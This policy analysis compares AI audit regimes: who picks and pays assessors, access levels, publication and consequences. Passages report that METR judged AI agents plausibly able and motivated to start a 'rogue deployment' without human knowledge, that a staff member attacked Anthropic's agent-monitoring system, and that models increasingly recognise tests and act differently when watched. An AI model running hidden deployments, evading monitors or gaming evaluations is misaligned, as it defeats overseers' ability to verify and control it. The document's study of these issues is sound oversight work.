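| Instrument | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the developer must show | What becomes public | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | High-level summary | State officials can read the report and may seek penalties for violations |
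| California AB 1405 | The client | The client | No set minimum, but the auditor must report gaps | Details about the auditor | The client receives the findings and suggested remedies |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer, at market rates | No set minimum | No duty to publish results | No automatic consequence |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer | Adequate access and information | Summaries, where needed to address the risk | Developer must take it into account; Commission can step in |
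| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission | The model, including source code if requested | No set minimum | Required fixes, withdrawal or fines |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Not specified | Nothing required | Board committee must see that the company fixes the problem |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Developer, among licensed auditors | Developer | Unredacted records and staff, in the earlier draft | Safety framework | Penalties for violations |

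### One unsupported claim under each set of rules

Suppose a developer publishes the claim that its model poses a "very low risk" of helping a novice build a biological weapon, and an auditor finds that every test prompt was written in an expert's style. The claim may be true, but the tests don't support it. In May 2026, METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's claim on automated research.

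In Illinois, the result would depend on the developer's framework. If the framework promised tests with novices, the auditor would have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could read about it. If it promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor might conclude that the developer had complied. An annual audit could also come late. If the developer made the claim in February 2028 and the auditor reported in December, the public would have relied on the claim for ten months, and a newer model might have replaced the one it covered.

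In California, the developer could avoid the problem by never commissioning an audit. If it hired a registered auditor to check its compliance with state law, the auditor would have to describe the deficiency and suggest remedies where appropriate, but only to the developer. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The original claim might fall under that exception, but repeating it after an auditor had explained what was wrong with it would be much harder to defend.

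Under the European code, an outside evaluator would ideally have tested the model with novices before its release. The developer would decide whether the risk was acceptable and report to the Commission's AI Office. If the AI Office doubted the developer's conclusion, it could ask for more documents, run its own tests and, if those tests raised serious concerns, require changes. None of the other instruments in force gives an official a clear way to have the model retested when a claim is unsupported.

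The accord might not lead anyone to examine the claim, because the outside assessor looks at whether controls work as intended. An assessor who did notice the problem would tell the board committee, which has to make sure the company deals with any issues. The committee could decide that the company should run better tests, without having to tell anyone outside.

The FRONTIER Act would probably bring the auditor closer to assessing the safety claim itself, since Fathom describes the Act's standard as adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. But missing evidence is the sort of early gap that Fathom thinks the government lacks the tools to address. In New York, no auditor would have to examine the claim.

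In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a more direct rule, which the Assembly committee quotes. An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of the report's information, analytical rigour and redactions, saying where it disagreed. METR uses similar criteria when it reviews Anthropic. The evaluator could also publish concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. Under that rule, the public would learn that the claim was unsupported, whether or not anyone had broken the law.

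### Cost and the supply of auditors

Cost is unlikely to be a strong objection to audits for the companies that Illinois covers. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share at the largest developers.

The costs could matter more to the auditors. An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were $5 million and 20 auditors shared all of it equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small non-profit with better technical skills might not be able to. The final scheme may well cost less, and the state could cover part of it.

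Skilled auditors are scarcer than funding. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct. The law as signed partly meets these demands, and registration becomes compulsory more than two years after signing.

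TechNet, one of those trade groups, also objects that each state will develop its own version of good practice. It cites an Ohio proposal for verification organisations and a pilot programme in Connecticut. A developer that had to explain the same tests to five auditors under five sets of rules would waste the time of people who could be improving the tests. To limit this duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, as far as practicable.

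### Auditing before there are standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for deciding whether an AI model is dangerous. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring recognised industry standards only to the extent that appropriate ones are available. Opponents can reasonably argue that an audit without a clear standard is just one firm's opinion, and that a standard written too early may lock in weak tests.

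The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, argues that the lack of standards becomes harder to defend as AI systems grow more capable. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn which standards work was to try out a testing scheme. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory testing and government power to block unsafe models. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois act, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews.

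The supporters have the better case on compliance audits, because an auditor doesn't need a science of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and told its board. The opponents' case is stronger against certifying a model as safe, which requires a judgement on which experts still disagree.

Fathom proposes to deal with immature standards by having licensed verifiers compete and having the government remove those whose work fails in practice. But the disasters that matter most are rare, so a verifier's record may not show whether it is careless. Suppose a careless verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, and a careful verifier's clients have a 0.5% chance. After five years with five clients, the careless verifier would still have a clean record 78% of the time, and the careful one 88% of the time. Meanwhile, clients could choose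 whichever verifier was easier to satisfy, as Gujarat's factories did.

The government would therefore need more frequent signs of bad audits. Illinois developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Comparing those incidents with earlier audit reports would reveal more than waiting for a catastrophe, and backchecks would be even quicker.

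### When a certificate becomes a defence

A company that has passed an audit may use it in court to argue that it acted responsibly. An early version of SB 813 offered certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims. The signed law states only that an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system, so a judge or jury can consider the audit but doesn't have to accept it.

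A clean audit deserves more weight when careless developers rarely pass. Suppose 30% of the developers that end up in court were careless, and careful developers pass 95% of the time. If careless developers pass 60% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a given developer was careless from 30% to about 21%. If they pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 4%. To know which case applies, a court would need evidence about the auditor's record, and neither California law requires anyone to collect that evidence through routine checks.

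An unfavorable audit could help people suing the developer. Because AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their documents for ten years, a developer that commissions a voluntary audit creates evidence that a court might later order it to hand over. A cautious lawyer might advise against the audit, or suggest a scope that avoids the riskiest questions. The developer would have neither option if the audit were compulsory and its scope fixed.

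Courts can also examine safety claims without an auditor. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, before either of the state's new audit laws had taken effect. In a lawsuit, a state can seek internal documents that the company would not have shown an assessor and compare them with what the company told the public. But such a lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong, whereas an auditor may be able to challenge a claim while the company can still fix the problem.

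## The conditions for a trustworthy audit, compared across the cases

An audit's designers must decide who picks the assessor, who pays, and what the assessor may see and publish. These decisions differed greatly across the eight cases.

| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | What the checker could see | Who controlled publication | Who checked the checker | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
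| Boeing's representatives on the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The work Boeing gave them | Boeing largely decided what reached the FAA | The FAA, with 45 staff | Two crashes, then stricter rules |
| Gujarat's auditors under the new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Pollution, on visits the plants expected | Reports went to the plant and the regulator | Engineering colleges | False passes fell by about 80% |
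| Auditors of American listed companies | The company's independent directors | The company | The company's accounts and records | The auditor signs a public opinion | The PCAOB | Better audits, on indirect evidence |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange | The two companies, by agreement | Each ran its own tests | Public models, with some filters relaxed | The tester, after showing the other company | No outsider | Lessons for both, but no release at stake |
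| Public safety grades | The graders themselves | Not the companies | Public documents, sometimes a survey | The graders | Nobody | Some companies published more, perhaps for other reasons |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Unpublished evidence that Anthropic shared | METR, subject to redactions and sometimes a veto | Nobody | Anthropic corrected its reports |
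| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Donors, in METR's case | Selected models and records, and sometimes approved staff | OpenAI can request or make redactions | Nobody | No results by early December 2026 |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer posts a summary | State officials can read the report | Penalties for violations |

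Only the Gujarat trial assigned its rules at random, and it changed several at once. The other cases differ in too many ways to show what any single condition achieved. They can still show how a check fails when a condition is missing, and whether another condition can make up for it.

### Choosing the assessor

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that companies shouldn't choose their own assessors, although it supports the whole package of rules more strongly than it supports random assignment alone.

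Anthropic agreed to work with METR and still received severe criticism, which shows that an assessor can be honest even if the company chose it. But METR's reviews don't show what happens at companies that would choose someone else. If five of ten developers accepted a strict assessor and the other five hired a lenient one, every review by the strict assessor would look rigorous, but the public would learn little about the other five developers.

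If a developer can't choose its assessor, the one assigned may know less about its systems and need longer to learn them. As a compromise, the developer could reject assessors for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, and one could then be drawn at random from the rest. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that developers gain less by shopping around.

### Who should pay

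How auditors are paid may matter less than public debate suggests if someone inspects their work. American companies still pay their own auditors, yet audits seem to have improved after the PCAOB began inspecting them. In Gujarat, extra income alone didn't make auditors honest. No one inspects the work of AI assessors, so who pays them matters more.

Having the developer pay is the simplest model and could support many assessors. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an assessor may soften its findings to win the next contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An assessor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and few assessors could find seven leading AI developers willing to hire them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They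 wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but developers will still pay for the Illinois audits.

With a central fund, developers no longer pay their assessors directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and each assessor would have to hand over to another after a set period.

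The funding looks adequate. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a several-month audit would cost around $1 million or more, so even a $10 million contribution could pay for several. But a developer could threaten to leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report. The PCAOB avoids this problem because its levy is compulsory.

Philanthropy lets an assessor refuse all company money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one group of donors. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. At $600,000 each, that would pay for almost 120 short audits, though METR will also spend the money on research.

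METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, adds in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't conducting a particular evaluation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

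METR could end its dependence on free computing more easily than its dependence on developers for access to unreleased models. The models that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation would have cost about $400,000, less than 1% of METR's recent commitments. But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to sell it.

Assessors can also become dependent on donors. *Funders*, from the non-profit research group Epoch AI, lists $22.7 million that the group received from a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. An assessor with one dominant donor might be reluctant to disappoint it, and donors who fear AI may prefer alarming findings. METR's reviews show little sign of such pressure, since METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low.

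Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. Independent inspection of German steam boilers grew partly out of insurance. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a fatal explosion in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But an insurer has no financial stake in damage beyond its policy limit. If a policy covers $100 million and a disaster causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer does not pay for the other $9.9 billion. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for everyday risks from using AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms altogether.

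Government funding spares assessors from pleasing either developers or donors, but a new government can cut it, as the PCAOB's recent history shows.

### Access and the four assurance levels

The Boeing and METR cases show why access matters. In the Boeing case, the FAA never saw a worrying simulator result, while METR discovered a missing survey answer by asking Anthropic. But these cases don't show how many more errors an auditor finds with each increase in access.

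An auditor with narrow access can also be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways to make one. The auditor may test the best-behaved model and miss a riskier internal one, or test settings that the company later changes. Two components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model easy to steal.

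Miles Brundage and co-authors from many organisations developed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit can rule out. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI developers.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model with safeguards on and off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true |
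| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the model's internal workings, test logs, decision records and staff from several departments | The parts it sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant messages, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
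| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers of the checks don't know about |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence of dangerous hacking skills in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, it could report that it had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules. An auditor at either level could miss a secret model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

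They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons. The first is that an auditor who reads only what the company provides may have incomplete information. An employee can switch off a safety feature with a small change or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the auditor may see neither.

Tracking a company's computing power would help, but it has to be very precise. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 50 training runs of a certain size each year. An auditor who can account for 97% of that power has lost track of 1.5 runs' worth, so the company could have trained a hidden model.

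The evidence an auditor needs may also reveal secrets. Cryptography could help, because a *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. But these proofs still need too much computing for practical use at scale. In an early trial, Anthropic and UK AISI used protected hardware to test a model without exposing either side's secrets to the other, but the model was small and not in commercial use.

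The last condition is time, because a company can change a system minutes after an inspection. The higher assurance levels therefore need monitoring that detects changes as they happen. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

### Where the AI cases fall on the scale

The public safety grades fall below AAL-1 because they use almost no private information. The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange also falls below AAL-1, because the testers didn't examine how the other company made its decisions. METR once said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work was confidential and it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found.

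Brundage and colleagues place METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them worked at METR, but the rating is fair, because METR had private documents and relied heavily on Anthropic's answers to its checklist. The May 2026 review also fits AAL-1, because METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff. The October 2026 review was even lighter.

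METR's November 2026 assessment comes closer to AAL-2 because METR studied extensive data on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But the assessment addressed only one kind of risk, so it doesn't support a conclusion about the whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had wider coverage. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at four companies for that report and found that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Each company still decided which private facts METR could publish.

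METR has also tested safeguards inside companies. It reported in March 2026 that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. AAL-2 requires this kind of work, but METR's test covered only a limited set of systems.

Anthropic's new terms give six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff. This could support a full AAL-2 audit, but not AAL-3, which requires several auditors with authority to examine everything. At OpenAI, Apollo's four-month assignment has some AAL-2 features, including staff interviews and training records, but OpenAI limits the models and people Apollo can study. Transluce's six weeks of work look more like AAL-1, and Goodfire's work isn't an audit.

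The Illinois act doesn't set a level. Its phrase "materials reasonably necessary" could support AAL-2, or much less if the developer and its auditor read it narrowly.

### Freedom to publish

A right to publish does little good unless the assessor can also describe the conditions of its work. The biosecurity group SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, though OpenAI had agreed to five. NPR found this in a disclosure SecureBio made under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions for AI assessors. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, and readers who know this can give a reassuring result less weight.

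Disclosures of this kind take almost no effort and reveal no trade secrets. Publishing the evidence itself is riskier, because it may help attackers or competitors, and a developer that fears publication may share less. The cases show that a developer's control can hide important evidence, as in METR's November assessment, but they can't show how often such control changes a conclusion.

### Competence and accreditation

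The 2025 exchange supports the need for competent auditors. Both teams were highly skilled, but their tools made errors with the other company's less familiar models. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity causes errors, though from only one exchange.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that starts with basic training in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn further qualifications in fields such as biology or computer security. People without accreditation could do technical work under a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. The programme would also train university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

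Accreditation can slow the growth in the number of auditors if the examiners demand too much, and it can protect established firms from better newcomers. It also does little to fix bad incentives, as Andersen's licensed partners showed.

### An auditor for the auditors

Gujarat's backchecks and the studies of PCAOB inspections provide the best support for inspecting assessors. No AI assessor in the table faces anything similar.

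Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. A government would have to approve its standards. To limit political control, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and its funding would come from more than one source. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

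An overseer could inspect auditors' work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Suppose assessors carry out 50 AAL-1 audits a year and the overseer has 20% of them repeated, the same share of readings that Gujarat's colleges re-measured. At $600,000 each, the ten repeats would cost $6 million, far less than the PCAOB's budget of over $360 million. Developers would also have to admit a second team, and the overseer would need a standard for deciding which auditor was right.

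Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund public studies of audit quality. These studies could measure how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. METR's reviews would be a good place to start.

### Consequences

Honest audits changed behaviour in Gujarat mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment. This evidence is strong because it comes from the same randomised trial, though a pollution regulator makes simpler decisions than an AI regulator would. METR's criticism has led AI companies to correct reports, but no outside assessor's finding is publicly known to have forced a developer to cancel a release.

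Even without a general audit law, governments could put pressure on developers by refusing to buy unaudited AI for uses such as health and defence. Brundage and colleagues recommend this but note that some developers sell nothing to governments.

A developer that expects a bad finding to block a release has more reason to hide evidence, so strong penalties work best alongside good access and inspection. Small assessors might also avoid the most dangerous systems if a company could sue them over an honest report. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, but not those who are careless.

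### Private assessors and state institutes

In December 2025, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. A state institute doesn't need fees from developers, and it can draw on secret intelligence about weapons or hackers that a private assessor may never see.

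A government auditor has conflicts of its own. The government may want its AI industry to grow, or may use the same models in its armed forces. UK AISI also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, so it can face the same pressure as METR to stay on good terms with them. The European Commission is the exception, since it can demand access by law.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that separate auditors prevent one institution from controlling all scrutiny of AI. UK AISI's size weakens the first argument, at least for countries willing to pay. The second argument is stronger, and the PCAOB's recent changes of leadership and budget show the danger of relying on one public body.

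A mixed system would need clear boundaries. UK AISI helps fund METR, and METR has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. Neither arrangement is improper, but they would make UK AISI and the AI Office awkward choices to inspect METR's work.

### Whether audits give false comfort

The public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Accountants call this the "expectations gap." AI audits could create the same misunderstanding. For example, a company might advertise an AAL-1 audit of one model as proof that all its work is safe.

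The usual reply to the objection that audits can give false comfort is that certifiers should state a certificate's scope and assurance level clearly, and withdraw it when its conditions change. For example, a certificate could cover one model version with particular safeguards and lapse if the developer removes them. This helps careful readers, but many people will see only the word "audited". The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid a simple seal of safety, but it does little to support self-certification, which can give the same false comfort with less evidence.

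### Whether access leaks secrets

An assessor that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

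Giving more assessors access increases the risk of a leak. If each of five assessors had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material on their own premises and dividing it among separate teams. They should also compare it with the risk they already accept from thousands of employees. At least two leading developers have had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. The risk of leaks justifies careful vetting but not refusing all access.

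### Whether enough qualified people exist

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. That may be enough for the lower levels. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each release needed four teams of six people for a month, the work would take 480 person-months a year, or 40 full-time staff.

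The main difficulty is that releases cluster and some skills are very scarce. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI abilities, told NPR that assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. More notice would make better use of existing assessors. AAL-3 would require far more assessors, and Brundage and colleagues accept that there wouldn't be enough if every developer wanted the highest level now.

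### Shared staff and a shared outlook

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place assessors inside the company. Accenture also works with Anthropic to get businesses to use its AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Congress banned most such combinations of roles in financial auditing after Enron's collapse. Accenture's assessors may do honest work, but findings that hurt Anthropic's sales could also hurt another part of their own firm.

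Personal ties are harder to avoid because many experts have worked for AI companies and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would let someone who had recently left a developer do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

These rules deal with money and jobs, but not a shared outlook. People who trained together may overlook the same dangers even if none of them has a financial stake in the company being audited. The paper that proposes the rules has the same weakness, since its authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would work under those rules. A second assessor from another profession, such as accident investigation, might ask questions that AI specialists would not.

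### Whether the tests are good enough to grade

The most serious objection is that the tests themselves may be unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that groups of AI agents are harder still. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models think someone is watching.

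An outside grader can't repair a flawed test, but the developer's own grade depends on the same test, so this objection applies equally to self-certification. An outsider is also more likely to say publicly that the evidence is weak, as METR did in its May review of Anthropic.

Some tests still provide useful evidence. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. This objection also applies less to compliance audits, because they don't require anyone to predict what a model will do.
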